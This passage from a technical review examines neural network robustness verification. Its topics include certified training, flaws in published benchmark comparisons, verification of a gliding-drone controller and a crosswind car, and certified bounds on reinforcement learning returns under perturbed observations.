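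Training can fail if the radius increases too quickly. *Fast and Stable Interval Bounds Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2019) reports that training on MNIST with a target radius of 0.4 failed to converge when the radius rose 2.5 times faster than in the original schedule. For CIFAR-10, the original schedule raised the radius over 150 epochs, or passes through the training data. Even at that pace, one network with a target of 4/255 had no provably robust test images for more than 100 epochs.

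Later work shortened the schedules by choosing initial weights that keep the bounds from growing too fast. Many methods now raise epsilon exponentially for the first quarter of the ramp-up and linearly after that.

*BernBRS* (2026) describes a schedule that adjusts epsilon based on certified accuracy. Epsilon starts at a tenth of the target radius. After each epoch, the schedule multiplies it by 1.25 if certified accuracy is at least 80% and by 0.8 otherwise, so reaching the target takes at least 11 epochs. The schedule measures certified accuracy on test images, so the test set influences training and is no longer a fair measure of performance on new images.

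The final training radius can be larger than the radius used in verification, which leaves some margin for error on new images. Gowal and colleagues found that training at a larger radius made robustness carry over better to those images.

The larger radius can cost accuracy. For interval training on CIFAR-10, Kaulen and colleagues compared settings by their results at a verification radius of 8/255:

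| Training radius, relative to 8/255 | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 times | 62.20% | 28.33% |
| 1.00 times | 56.87% | 32.83% |
| 1.47 times | 50.98% | 35.35% |

These networks also differed in other settings, as the first two rows show, so the radius doesn't explain the whole difference. But Kaulen and colleagues analysed all their trials and found that the radius was one of the main influences on this trade-off.

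### Losses for other properties

The methods above train for classification robustness because their loss depends on the correct label. A differentiable logic can turn other properties into losses. It replaces "true" or "false" with a number that measures how badly the network violates the property, so that gradient descent can reduce it. In DL2, one such logic, the condition a ≤ b becomes the penalty max(0, a − b). Standard robustness then has the penalty

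max(0, ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ − δ).

If δ is 0.05 and the output changes by 0.45, the penalty is 0.40. If the output changes by 0.03, the penalty is 0.

Flinkow and colleagues used this loss to train a small convolutional network on MNIST with ε = 0.3 and δ = 0.05. At each step, PGD searched the ball for the point with the largest penalty, and training minimised a weighted sum of this penalty and the ordinary loss. They compared this method with ordinary training and with training that used a loss from fuzzy logic, which measures truth on a scale from 0 to 1.

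| Measure | Ordinary training | DL2 | Fuzzy logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 99.30% | 96.96% | 86.27% |
| Property held at random points | 85.64% | 98.08% | 99.15% |
| Property held under attack | 0.49% | 92.38% | 92.18% |

DL2 training reduced accuracy by 2.34 points and raised the share of test images for which PGD found no violation from almost zero to 92.38%. No verifier checked these results, so the property may hold for far fewer images. Flinkow and colleagues acknowledge that training with such losses gives almost no formal guarantees, and suggest adding ideas from certified training.

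The figures may also be slightly flattering, because each column shows the best of the last ten epochs, chosen by the test results themselves.

Clean accuracy is essential for interpreting such results, because a network that gave every image the same scores would satisfy standard robustness perfectly but be useless as a classifier. The fuzzy-logic network's output was the most stable at random points, but its accuracy of 86.27% is very low for MNIST.

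A network trained for one definition of robustness may not satisfy another. When Casadio and colleagues attacked their networks, those trained for Lipschitz robustness satisfied both the Lipschitz condition and standard robustness more often than those trained for standard robustness. Training for the stronger property thus helped with the weaker one it implies, but verification of these networks showed that it did not ensure classification robustness. Casadio and colleagues recommend first choosing the property to verify, then training for it.

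### Problems with published comparisons

Papers on certified training usually compare one network per method. Kaulen and colleagues argue that this is misleading because every method can trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy. Their best SABR networks for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 included one with 79.90% clean and 64.49% certified accuracy, and another with 81.96% and 64.11%. Reporting only one would hide this trade-off, since neither is better on both measures.

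They therefore looked for each method's Pareto front, the networks that no other network beats on one measure without doing worse on the other. They tested four methods on the same seven-layer design, automatically searching 300 settings for each method and benchmark. They then used alpha-beta-CROWN to verify the most promising networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

The search showed that many methods had been poorly tuned in earlier papers. The table lists results from CTBench, an earlier benchmark that also aimed for fair comparisons, beside those of similar or better networks from the new search. CROWN-IBP is interval training that uses CROWN to tighten the bounds on the final scores.

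| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CTBench: clean / certified | New search: clean / certified |
|---|---|---|
| Interval training | 67.49% / 55.99% | 69.18% / 55.99% |
| CROWN-IBP | 67.60% / 57.11% | 76.33% / 60.94% |
| SABR | 77.86% / 63.61% | 80.15% / 64.44% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82% / 64.41% | 79.87% / 64.54% |

At 8/255, all four methods, including the interval training of 2018, performed about equally well. On TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, the new search raised the certified accuracy of MTL-IBP at 1/255 from 27.73% to 30.67%. Melis and colleagues had compared AD-CERT with the 27.73% figure and reported 28.19% as a new record, so better tuning of an older method improved results more than the new method did.

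Another problem is that researchers commonly choose settings by their results on the test images. Kaulen and colleagues did this in their main study so their results would be comparable with earlier ones. They then repeated the search for CIFAR-10 with a fifth of the training images set aside for choosing settings. This gave worse test results for every method at 2/255, and nearly always at 8/255. They conclude that published figures substantially overstate how well these methods work on new images. However, setting images aside may also have left fewer for training, which could explain part of the drop.

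### Variation between random seeds

Training also depends on a random seed, which determines choices such as a network's initial weights and the order of the training images. Le and Cao verified ten MNIST networks that differed only in their seed. They stopped training each network once it reached 99.4% test accuracy, and they gave alpha-beta-CROWN five minutes per query. They ran a similar experiment, at much smaller radii, on networks that detect frost in images of the Martian surface.

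| Networks | Standard deviation of clean accuracy | Standard deviation of share proved robust |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.006 | 0.057 points | 22.3 points |
| MNIST, ε = 0.007 | 0.057 points | 28.9 points |
| MNIST, ε = 0.008 | 0.057 points | 20.5 points |
| Mars frost, ε = 0.0003 to 0.0009 | 0.198 points | 4.9 to 11.8 points |

The most and least robust MNIST networks differed in robustness by as much as 83 points, although their accuracy was almost the same. Choosing the best-scoring seed is not a reliable solution. When Le and Cao split the test images into two halves, the MNIST networks that did well on one half also did well on the other, with correlations of at least 0.97. For Mars frost, the correlation was as low as 0.31, possibly in part because each half had only 50 images.

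Le and Cao also surveyed 11 papers on certified robustness. Each paper's largest improvement was between 2 and 10 points, and none of the papers reported confidence intervals. Le and Cao argue that many of these gains are too small to be convincing.

That conclusion doesn't follow directly from the experiment, because the networks had only ordinary training. The chosen radii also exaggerate the differences. The average share proved robust falls most steeply around these radii, so networks with only slightly different critical epsilons can have very different success rates.

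Certified training appears to be much more consistent. Kaulen and colleagues retrained their CIFAR-10 networks for radius 2/255 with three seeds per setting and found standard deviations of at most about 0.5 points, so a gain of several points is unlikely to be due to the seed alone. But many differences between recent methods are smaller, including AD-CERT's 0.47-point lead over the best tuned MTL-IBP network at this radius.

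## A gliding drone with a numerical controller

The image classifiers and the ACAS Xu networks choose from a short list of answers. Many controllers instead output a number, such as how far to move a rudder. In *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control*, Kessler, Komendantskaya and colleagues trained and verified such a network for a small gliding drone.

### The drone and its network

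The drone imitates the seed of *Alsomitra macrocarpa*, the Javan cucumber. The seed weighs about 500 times as much as a dandelion seed but glides so well that it descends at a similar speed. Drones of this shape could carry sensors for weather or air pollution. The drone in this study is a two-dimensional computer simulation, without turbulence, of a falling plate 7 centimetres long.

The drone steers by shifting its centre of mass along the plate. Its task is to follow a straight line that descends at 45 degrees. Every half second, the network receives six numbers:

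- the velocity along the plate
- the velocity perpendicular to the plate
- the speed of rotation
- the pitch angle
- the horizontal position
- the height

The network outputs the displacement of the centre of mass as a fraction of the plate's length. This ranges from 0.181 to 0.193, so the centre of mass moves by less than a millimetre in total. The network has only 11 hidden neurons, in layers of six, four and one.

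Kessler and colleagues trained the network by behaviour cloning, in which a network learns to reproduce the decisions of an existing controller. They used a hand-tuned PID controller, a conventional type that computes a correction from the current error, the accumulated past error and the rate at which the error is changing. They simulated nine 20-second flights from different heights and trained the network on the controller's recorded decisions. This was not reinforcement learning, because the network received no reward and did not learn from the consequences of its own actions.

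The paper compares this "naive" network with an "adversarial" network of the same size. Training the adversarial network involved using PGD to search the ball around each training point for the worst input. Its loss was the ordinary error plus a penalty, which was the largest ratio found between a change in output and the change in input that caused it. This penalty discourages steep responses.

### What replaces the label

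Regression networks output numbers rather than labels. Requiring the same number throughout a ball would be too strict, because a useful controller has to respond to its inputs. Robustness for regression therefore allows some change in the output, and can be either standard or Lipschitz.

For standard robustness, the tolerance δ must be small compared with the output's range. The drone's δ of 0.001 is a twelfth of the range. With a δ of 0.012, the output could move from one end of the range to the other, so every controller that stays within its range would pass.

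It also matters which value the output has to stay close to. Zhang and Frank (2026), in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, use the model's own prediction at the centre, which is available whenever the model runs. The correct value may be unknown at that point. They study randomised smoothing, which replaces a network's output with its average over many noisy copies of the input. The simplest of their guarantees, for an L2 ball, is

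guaranteed radius = σ · √(ln(1 + δ²/C)),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and C is the variance of the network's output under that noise. If δ equals the output's standard deviation, the radius is 0.83σ. Doubling δ raises it to 1.27σ. Zhang and Frank obtain larger radii by also estimating the slope of the smoothed function. In practice these guarantees hold only with high probability, because the variance and slope are estimates from random samples.

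### The local property line by line

For the drone, the local property is Property 5. It uses an L-infinity ball around each training point x and requires that

for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, |f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ L/ε.

Kessler and colleagues wrote the specification in Vehicle, with ε and L as parameters that the user sets at run time. They rescaled the six inputs to a common range so that one ε could apply to all of them. If each input runs from 0 to 1, ε = 0.01 allows the horizontal position to change by about 0.4 metres and the pitch by about half a degree.

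The formula calls the network twice, at x and at x′. To get around Marabou's limit of one call, Kessler and colleagues merged two copies of the network into one file with twelve inputs and two outputs. The listing then works as follows:

- `validPerturbation` sets the first six entries of the perturbation to zero, so the first copy receives the training point itself.
- `boundedByEpsilon` keeps each input of the second copy within ε of the matching input of the first.
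- `validInput` keeps the inputs within the range of the training data.
- `standardRobustness` subtracts the second copy's output from a value called `output` and requires the result to be at most `Lipschitz / epsilon`.
- The final line uses `foreach` to apply this test to every training point, with the recorded training output as the value of `output`.

The subtraction does not match the formula. It has no absolute value, so it limits how far the network's output may fall but not how far it may rise. It also uses the recorded output where the formula uses the network's own output at the centre. The specification never uses the first copy's output, so one copy would have been enough.

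As a result, a network can fail simply because it imitates the PID controller inaccurately. Suppose the recorded value is 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the network outputs 0.55 everywhere in the ball. Its output is stable, but it differs from the recorded value by 0.15, which violates a limit of 0.1. If the output instead jumped from 0.70 to 1.00 within the ball, the network would pass.

Kessler and colleagues state that any counterexample to Property 5 also violates Lipschitz robustness with the same L. This is true of the formula for any ε below 1, but not of the listing. The network that always outputs 0.55 is a counterexample to the property as listed, yet it satisfies the Lipschitz condition for every L.

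### Dividing by epsilon

A Lipschitz bound would allow the output to change by at most L × ε within the ball. Property 5 allows a change of up to L/ε, which is 10,000 times as much at ε = 0.01 and ten billion times as much at ε = 0.00001. This limit also becomes looser as the ball shrinks, when it should tighten. Kessler and colleagues acknowledge that the property is weaker than Lipschitz robustness and amounts to standard robustness with δ = L/ε. They chose it because they could not include the input distance in the formula.

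They tested four values of each parameter. The permitted changes are:

| ε | L = 0.00001 | L = 0.0001 | L = 0.001 | L = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.0001 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 |

How strict these limits are depends on the units of the output, which seems to have been rescaled to run from 0 to 1, like the inputs. Some training points failed at a limit of 0.1, which would be trivial in physical units because the range is only 0.012 wide. If so, ten of the 16 combinations allow a change at least as large as the whole range and are close to trivial. Both networks scored 100% on all ten.

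The other six combinations are more informative. The percentages are the shares of training points at which Marabou proved the property.

| ε | L | Permitted change, L/ε | Lipschitz limit, L × ε | Naive | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.00001 | 0.1 | 0.000000001 | 96.1% | 99.7% |
| 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.1 | 0.0000001 | 98.5% | 99.7% |
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.00001 | timed out | 92.5% |
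| 0.001 | 0.00001 | 0.01 | 0.00000001 | 17.0% | 23.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.000001 | timed out | 13.6% |
| 0.01 | 0.00001 | 0.001 | 0.0000001 | timed out | 0% |

The adversarial network did one to seven percentage points better wherever both networks have a result. Kessler and colleagues call this a marginal improvement.

Some of the failures probably reflect poor imitation rather than a lack of robustness. In the first row, an input can move by only 0.0001, so the output could change by 0.1 only if its slope were about 1,000. More likely, the naive network's output was already about 0.1 below the recorded value at those points. Flinkow and colleagues trained a larger network for the same drone, and its typical error was 0.00036 in physical units, or 3% of the output's range. An error of that size would exceed a limit of 0.01 on the rescaled output even if the input did not change.

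The naive network's first two results are inconsistent if they cover the same training points. Both allow a change of 0.1, so the success rate cannot be higher for the larger balls, yet it rises from 96.1% to 98.5%. Kessler and colleagues do not explain this.

One possibility is that timeouts left some points out. Kessler and colleagues report a timeout only if Marabou failed to finish 100 points, so other results may also cover only part of the data. Nine 20-second flights with a decision every half second would give 360 points. Six of the eight percentages strictly between 0 and 100 correspond to whole numbers of points out of 360. The two exceptions are 98.5% and 17.0%, the naive network's results at ε = 0.001, which may therefore come from a smaller set. (The paper gives 24 decisions per flight, or 216 points in total, but 99.7% is not a possible share of 216.)

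The timeouts are surprising for such a small network. The first copy has a fixed input, so only the 11 neurons in the second copy can be undecided. That leaves at most 2,048 combinations of active and inactive neurons, and each combination is a small linear problem. The solver may be the cause, since Kessler and colleagues mention unresolved issues with Marabou.

### Properties of the whole input region

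With six inputs scaled from 0 to 1, even 360 separate balls of radius 0.01 would fill only about one part in 43 million of the input region. The drone would never visit most of the rest, but a gust could easily carry it away from the recorded flights.

Kessler and colleagues therefore also tested four global properties, which apply to every input within the range of the training data. Each property describes a situation using a distance y* from the target line. An output above 0.187 pitches the drone down, and one below that pitches it up.

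| Situation | Required output | Result |
|---|---|---|
| at least y* above the line | at least 0.187 | proved from y* = 46 (naive) or 30 (adversarial) |
| at least y* below the line | at most 0.187 | proved from y* = 42 for both networks |
| within y* of the line, at an intermediate pitch | between 0.184 and 0.19 | failed for every y* |
| up to y* above the line, moving fast and pitching down quickly | at most 0.187 | proved for every y* |

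These properties relate two inputs, height and horizontal position, so separate limits on each input cannot express them. Marabou accepts constraints that relate inputs, but Kessler and colleagues warn that not every verifier does.

They describe the distances in the first two rows as too large to be useful in practice. Some of these proofs may even be vacuous. The horizontal position in the training data goes up to 41.7. If the greatest height is about 4.3, the highest starting point in a later test, no valid input is more than 46 above the line. The naive network would then pass the first property at y* = 46 because no input remains to test. The second property has a threshold of 42 for every network tested, including two trained with differentiable logics, which also suggests that 42 marks the edge of the input region.

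The fourth property describes behaviour that is absent from the training data, yet every network satisfied it. In contrast, the conventionally trained network of Flinkow and colleagues violated a local version of the property at every random point they tested. The networks and exact conditions differ, so the two results do not contradict each other, but a network trained to imitate the PID controller does not necessarily satisfy the property.

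Flinkow and colleagues also trained networks for the actual Lipschitz condition, with L = 0.3, in a region close to the line. After ordinary training, PGD found a violation for every test point. Training with a fuzzy-logic loss reduced this to about 6% of test points, but raised the typical error from 0.00036 to 0.0022. That is a large loss of accuracy, since a controller that always output the midpoint of the range would never be off by more than 0.006.

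### Comparing two runs anywhere

The four global properties each concern a single run of the network. Global robustness compares two. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, define it for an input region Ω as

for every x and x′ in Ω with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, |f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ δ.

In local robustness, x is a known point, so f(x) is a number we can compute before calling the verifier. Here x can also vary, so the verifier has to consider every pair of nearby inputs. Properties that relate several runs are called hyperproperties. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) uses the term for properties that must hold for any input, including those far from the data.

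Bounding the two copies of the network separately gives loose bounds on the difference between their outputs. Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) and both inputs range from 0 to 1. Its output lies between 0 and 2 in each copy, so separate bounds allow the two outputs to differ by 2. But if the copies' inputs differ by at most 0.1, their weighted sums differ by at most 0.3. A ReLU never increases a difference, so the outputs also differ by at most 0.3. RaVeN, an existing verifier, propagates bounds on such differences from layer to layer.

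Fukuda and colleagues built SABRE, which adds branch and bound to RaVeN. SABRE splits on which copy of a neuron has the larger weighted sum, rather than on whether one neuron is active. They tested it on 230 global robustness queries about ACAS Xu networks, with ε = 0.1 and a limit of seven minutes per query. RaVeN solved 42 and SABRE solved another 67, which left more than half unsolved. Splitting on individual neurons solved at most 12 beyond RaVeN's 42. The standard ACAS Xu queries, which the best competition verifiers all solve, are also global but involve only one run.

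SABRE is less suited to some image classifiers. On CIFAR-10, it solved fewer queries than splitting on individual neurons did. For all the image networks, both inputs had to stay in a small region around one image, so those results do not establish robustness across all images.

### From the network to the flight

The properties above don't include the equations of motion, so they don't show where the drone will fly. Kessler and colleagues addressed this with CORA, a reachability tool. CORA starts from a set of possible states and, one short time step at a time, computes a larger set that is certain to contain every state the system can reach.

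The drone started at a height between 1.43 and 4.29, with every other quantity fixed. The goal was to be within a distance of 2 from the line after 20 seconds. CORA proved this for the adversarial network but not for the naive one. The naive network may still meet the goal, since the proof could have failed only because CORA's sets also include states the drone cannot reach. Kessler and colleagues add that the adversarial network may simply have learned the task better.

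The calculation was hard even for this narrow range of starts because the sets tended to grow exponentially. Kessler and colleagues had to simplify the equations, divide the starting heights into smaller intervals and use time steps of 0.01 seconds, and some runs still took more than eight hours. The result covers only 20 seconds, whereas a real drone of this kind could stay in the air much longer.

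### A guarantee for unlimited time

Daggitt and colleagues proved a guarantee with no time limit for a simpler system, a car on a straight road in a crosswind. The wind changes by at most 1 unit per time step, and the position sensor is off by at most 0.25. A network receives the current and previous sensor readings, s₁ and s₀, and its output f(s₁, s₀) is added to the car's sideways velocity. The car then moves by its velocity plus the wind.

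The proof needs only one property of the network. Whenever both readings are between −3.25 and 3.25,

−1.25 < f(s₁, s₀) + 2s₁ − s₀ < 1.25.

This property has no dataset and no epsilon-ball. It requires the network's output to be within 1.25 of s₀ − 2s₁. When this is substituted into the equations for the car, the old positions and velocities cancel. The next position is then a sum of four terms:

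| Term | Largest size |
|---|---|
| twice the current sensor error | 0.5 |
| the previous sensor error | 0.25 |
| the change in the wind | 1 |
| the network's deviation from s₀ − 2s₁ | just under 1.25 |

The total is less than 3, so the car stays within 3 units of the centre line. Its next sensor reading is then within 3.25, so the property applies again at the following step. If the car starts safely, the same argument works at every later step.

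Marabou checks the property of the network, and a theorem prover checks that any controller with this property keeps the car on the road. Daggitt and colleagues completed the second part in four theorem provers. Each proof assumes that Marabou's result is correct, so an error in Marabou or in Vehicle could still invalidate the conclusion. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer had earlier divided the work in a similar way and obtained guarantees for unlimited time, but they joined the two parts by hand.

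The car moves in discrete steps with simple linear equations. Daggitt and colleagues also proved a guarantee for unlimited time in a continuous model of a device that doses an antibiotic. Such a proof would be harder for the drone, because its lift and drag depend on its speed and angle in complicated ways. It would first require finding a property of the network that is strong enough to keep the drone near its line and simple enough for a verifier to check. Kessler and colleagues' four global properties describe sensible steering, but no one has proved that a network satisfying them would follow the line.

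## Reinforcement learning agents with perturbed observations

A proof about one epsilon-ball covers a single decision, as the drone's properties do. A reinforcement learning agent's return depends on a long sequence of decisions, each of which affects what the agent observes next. Whether local robustness protects the return therefore depends on the environment as well as the network.

### An adversary that changes only the observation

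*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* models an agent that acts on an altered observation, while its reward and next state depend on the true state s. For example, a car with a GPS error steers by the position it reads, but its true position determines whether it hits a wall. An adversary picks the observation from a set B(s), which in the experiments is the L-infinity ball of radius ε around s.

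For a fixed policy, finding the worst adversary is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. The adversary's actions are the observations it can show the agent, and its reward is the negative of the agent's reward.

The paper illustrates the model with three states in a circle and two actions, "stay" and "move". Moving earns 1 point in state 1, and staying earns 1 point in states 2 and 3. With γ = 0.99 and no adversary, the best policy has a return of 100 from every state. The table shows returns when the adversary can show the agent any state in place of the true one.

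| Policy | From state 1 | From state 2 | From state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move in state 1, stay in states 2 and 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Choose at random | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |

The first policy is best without an adversary, but it loses all its reward with one because the adversary can make it choose the wrong action every time. The other three ignore the observation, so the adversary can't affect them. With the adversary, no policy is best from every starting state. To get 100 from states 2 and 3, the agent must stay even when it observes state 1, but staying earns nothing if it really is in state 1.

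### A bound on the lost return

The paper proves that the adversary's effect is limited if the policy changes little within each ball:

largest loss of return ≤ α · (largest change in the policy within any ball), where α = 2 · (1 + γ/(1 − γ)²) · R.

The left side is the largest difference, over all starting states, between the return without an adversary and the return with the worst adversary. R is the largest absolute reward for a single step.

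The change in the policy is the total variation distance between the action probabilities at s and at the altered observation, which is half the sum of their absolute differences. If the agent turns left with probability 0.7 at s and 0.6 at the altered observation, and otherwise turns right, the distance is 0.1. For a deterministic policy, the distance is 0 if the action stays the same and 1 if it changes.

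The factor γ/(1 − γ)² reflects how the effects of perturbations accumulate over time. With γ = 0.99, roughly the next 1/(1 − γ) = 100 steps matter. The adversary can change the action at each of them, and each change can affect rewards over about 100 later steps.

This makes the bound very loose. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, α is 19,802, but the return can never exceed 100. The bound is then informative only if the policy changes by less than about 0.005. For a deterministic policy, the bound on the loss is either 0 or 19,802. The true loss for the first policy in the table is 100.

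The bound also requires the largest change over all states, including those the agent never visits. Verifying balls around a dataset of observations is therefore not enough to apply it.

### When the disturbed run is identical

A simpler argument works for a single run in a deterministic environment. Record the states s₀, s₁, s₂, … and the actions of a run without an adversary. Suppose a verifier proves that the agent's action is constant on the ball around each of these states. Then:

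1. The disturbed run also starts in s₀.
2. If the disturbed run is in state sₜ at step t, the agent's observation is inside the ball around sₜ, so the agent takes the same action as before.
3. The same action in the same state gives the same reward and leads to the same next state, sₜ₊₁.

By induction, the two runs are identical and have the same return. This holds for any adversary, even one that knows the network and remembers every earlier step. The argument applies to the whole run for perturbation radii up to the smallest critical epsilon along it.

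The 2020 experiments include a case where this works, with deep Q-networks as the agents. These networks estimate the return that would follow each possible action (its Q-value) and choose the action with the highest estimate. Training added a penalty when another action's Q-value could exceed the best action's within an L-infinity ball of radius 1/255 around the observation. The table compares ordinary agents with agents trained using a penalty computed by bound propagation.

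| Atari game | Ordinary agent: normal score / under PGD | Penalised agent: normal score / under PGD | Penalised agent: actions proved constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 / −21 | 21 / 21 | 100% |
| Freeway | 34 / 0 | 30 / 30 | 100% |
| BankHeist | 1,308 / 56 | 1,235 / 1,232 | 98.4% |

Pong scores range from −21 (worst) to 21 (best). At every step of the tested runs, the agent would have chosen the same action for any observation in the epsilon-ball around the one it received, so no adversary limited to this radius could have changed the score.

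Another version of the Pong agent used PGD to compute the penalty. It also scored 21 under attack, but the tool could not prove that any of its actions stayed the same under perturbation. Image classifiers trained against PGD show the same pattern.

### Where the argument fails

A single unverified state invalidates the proof, because if the adversary can change the action there, the run may continue through unchecked states. Finding the worst return requires following every possible action, which means up to mⁿ runs for m possible actions at each of n unverified states. In a game of 1,000 steps, a verification rate of 98.4% leaves 16 unverified steps, and two possible actions at each give 65,536 runs. The number grows further if the new runs pass through other unverified states.

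The percentage of verified actions is hard to interpret. In the game RoadRunner, the penalised agent had only 47.5% of its actions verified, yet its average score was about 44,700 both with and without a PGD attack. The attack may have missed a damaging perturbation, or most possible changes may have been harmless.

When transitions are random, one recorded run no longer determines which states the agent will visit. The argument still works if the action is constant around every state the agent could reach, but there are usually too many such states to check.

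New starting states have the same effect. The Pong result covers 50 episodes. If their starting conditions were independent random draws, we could conclude from 50 fully verified runs, with 95% confidence, that at least 94% of starting conditions lead to fully verified runs. Like certified accuracy on a test set, this is a statistical estimate, not a guarantee for any particular new start.

With continuous actions, such as the force on a robot's joint, the action is almost never exactly constant on a ball. A verifier can only bound how much it changes, which is standard robustness. Small changes may add up over many steps. Suppose each step multiplies the deviation by k and adds a new one of at most δ. After 50 steps, the deviation can reach about 10δ if k = 0.9, 50δ if k = 1 and 1,164δ if k = 1.1. The same policy may therefore work in a system that corrects its own errors but fail in an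 unstable one. As the deviation grows, the agent may also leave the region where the verifier checked its policy.

Reachability analysis, which Kessler and colleagues used for the drone, tracks such deviations but has a similar difficulty. *Neural Network Verification in Control* (Everett, 2021) explains that a controller's outputs affect its next inputs, so any looseness in the bounds compounds over time.

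Without a proof, the strength of the attack largely determines how robust an agent appears. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* tests agents on Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, with ε = 0.05 on rescaled inputs. An ordinary agent scored 4,620 without an attack and 4,589 under an older attack, so it seemed robust. A new attack reduced its score to 914. This attack trains a separate network to estimate how good each action is, then searches the ball for an observation that makes the agent choose a bad action.

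Penalising changes in the policy helped here too. On Humanoid, a more complex robot, the new attacks at ε = 0.075 cut an ordinary agent's score from 5,271 to 884, but they cut the score of an agent trained with the penalty only from 6,624 to 6,074.

### Choosing the action with the best worst case

If a verifier reports that an image classifier is not robust at some input, a person can inspect the image, but a reinforcement learning agent has to act even when its network is not robust at the current observation. Everett, Lütjens and How (2020), in *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, therefore use bounds to choose the action. Their method leaves the trained Q-network unchanged. At each step, it computes a lower bound on each action's Q-value over the epsilon-ball around the observation, then takes the action with the highest lower bound.

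The ball is centred on the observation because the agent doesn't know the true state. The ball contains the true state as long as the observation is within ε of it.

For example, suppose a robot observes a pedestrian at a distance of d = 2 metres, and its network gives these Q-values:

- continue: 10d − 10
- slow down: 2d + 4

At d = 2, continuing has a value of 10 and slowing down has a value of 8, so the ordinary agent continues. If the distance could be off by 0.5 metres, the lowest values are 5 for continuing and 7 for slowing down, so the cautious agent slows down. Its choice switches at ε = 0.25, and a larger radius makes it more cautious.

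Everett and colleagues allow a separate radius for each input, which can be 0 for a quantity the agent knows exactly. The calculation runs while the agent is acting, so it has to be fast. They use Fast-Lin, a linear relaxation that can check an MNIST image in under 0.2 seconds.

They report improved robustness in simulated pedestrian avoidance, in balancing a pole on a cart and in Pong. But the lower bounds apply to the network's estimates, which may be wrong. A standard Q-network also learns to estimate the return of an agent that will later see accurate observations and choose the action with the highest Q-value. If the observations remain perturbed and the agent remains cautious, the actual return may be lower than the bound.

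### A certified lower limit on total reward

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020) described a certified reward as impossible for most tasks because environments are so complex. *CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) computed such certificates for several games and a driving simulator, under restrictive conditions.

Their method applies randomised smoothing to the Q-values, so the agent chooses the action with the highest average over 10,000 noisy copies of the observation. Rescale the Q-values to run from 0 to 1, and let q₁ and q₂ be the averages for the best and second-best actions. The action is then constant within an L2 ball of radius

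r = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂)),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.1, q₁ = 0.8 and q₂ = 0.6, the radius is about 0.029. More noise increases the first factor but tends to bring the averages closer together, so the best σ differs between games.

The strongest of these reward certificates handles unverified states by searching through the alternative actions. It requires a deterministic environment and a simulator that can return to an earlier state. Suppose an undisturbed run has a return of 3, and its three states have radii of 0.05, 0.02 and 0.04. For ε below 0.02, no action can change and the return stays at 3. At 0.02, the second action can change, so the search tries the alternative and follows the new run to its end. If that run has a return of 1, the lower bound on the return drops to 1. The search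 then moves to the next radius at which some action on either run can change.

The result applies to one starting state. The search can take exponential time, and some searches took four to five days. Wu and colleagues limited the searches to 200 steps in the Atari games and 10 in the driving simulator and the pole-balancing task. They ran other pole-balancing tests for 200 steps.

On Freeway, one of the most robust agents had certified radii of about 1.6 at σ = 1. Changing every value in a 210-by-160 colour frame by one brightness step produces a perturbation with an L2 norm of about 1.25, so a radius of 1.6 covers the whole L-infinity ball of radius 1/255. The guaranteed return was still modest. At ε = 1.2, the search certified a score of 2 over 200 steps with σ = 0.75, and 1 with σ = 1.

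For Pong, the search gave useful limits only at small radii, even for the agent whose actions had been proved constant by bound propagation. The two results don't conflict, because they use different norms and smoothing changes the agent.

The Pong radii also followed a regular cycle, large when the ball was approaching the agent's paddle and small just after the opponent missed the ball, when the agent's action hardly matters. A small radius is therefore not always dangerous, which is one reason to certify the return as well as the actions.

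The limits hold only with some probability, because the averages come from random samples. Wu and colleagues accept a 5% chance of error at each state and give the overall confidence as 0.95ᴺ, where N is the number of states the adversary could attack during the search. That confidence is 60% for 10 states and 0.6% for 100. They expect N to be small because real attackers can usually disturb only a few steps, but in their model the adversary can attack at every step. Reducing the error per state to 0.05% would give about 95% confidence for 100 states and make the margins of error only 1.6 times as wide.

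Two cheaper certificates add noise to whole runs instead of searching. For H steps, the median return under attack is at least as high as a lower percentile of the returns without an attack:

percentile = Φ(−ε√H/σ).

If H = 500 and ε = 0.045σ, this is the 16th percentile. The other certificate concerns the average return, and Wu and colleagues consider it too loose for practical use. Neither certificate covers an adversary that reacts to the noise during the run. The adversary in the 2020 model reacts this way because it sees the current state, which depends on earlier noise.

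Recent work has extended such certificates to other measures of performance. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, certify a quantity that penalises variable returns:

(1/β) · ln(average of e^(βX)),

where X is the return and β is negative. Suppose β = −0.1. A policy that always returns 50 has a value of 50, while one that returns 0 or 100 with equal probability has a value of only 6.9, although its average is the same.

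They find that training agents to avoid risk generally raises the certified limit, especially when the adversary is strong. Too much risk aversion lowers it again because the policies become overly conservative. This holds even when the certificate is for the ordinary average return.

Their ε is a budget for the whole episode, whereas Wu and colleagues allow a change of size ε at every step. In the L2 norm, an adversary that spreads its budget evenly over 200 steps can change each observation by only about ε/14. The method also doesn't directly cover the L-infinity balls used in most verification work.

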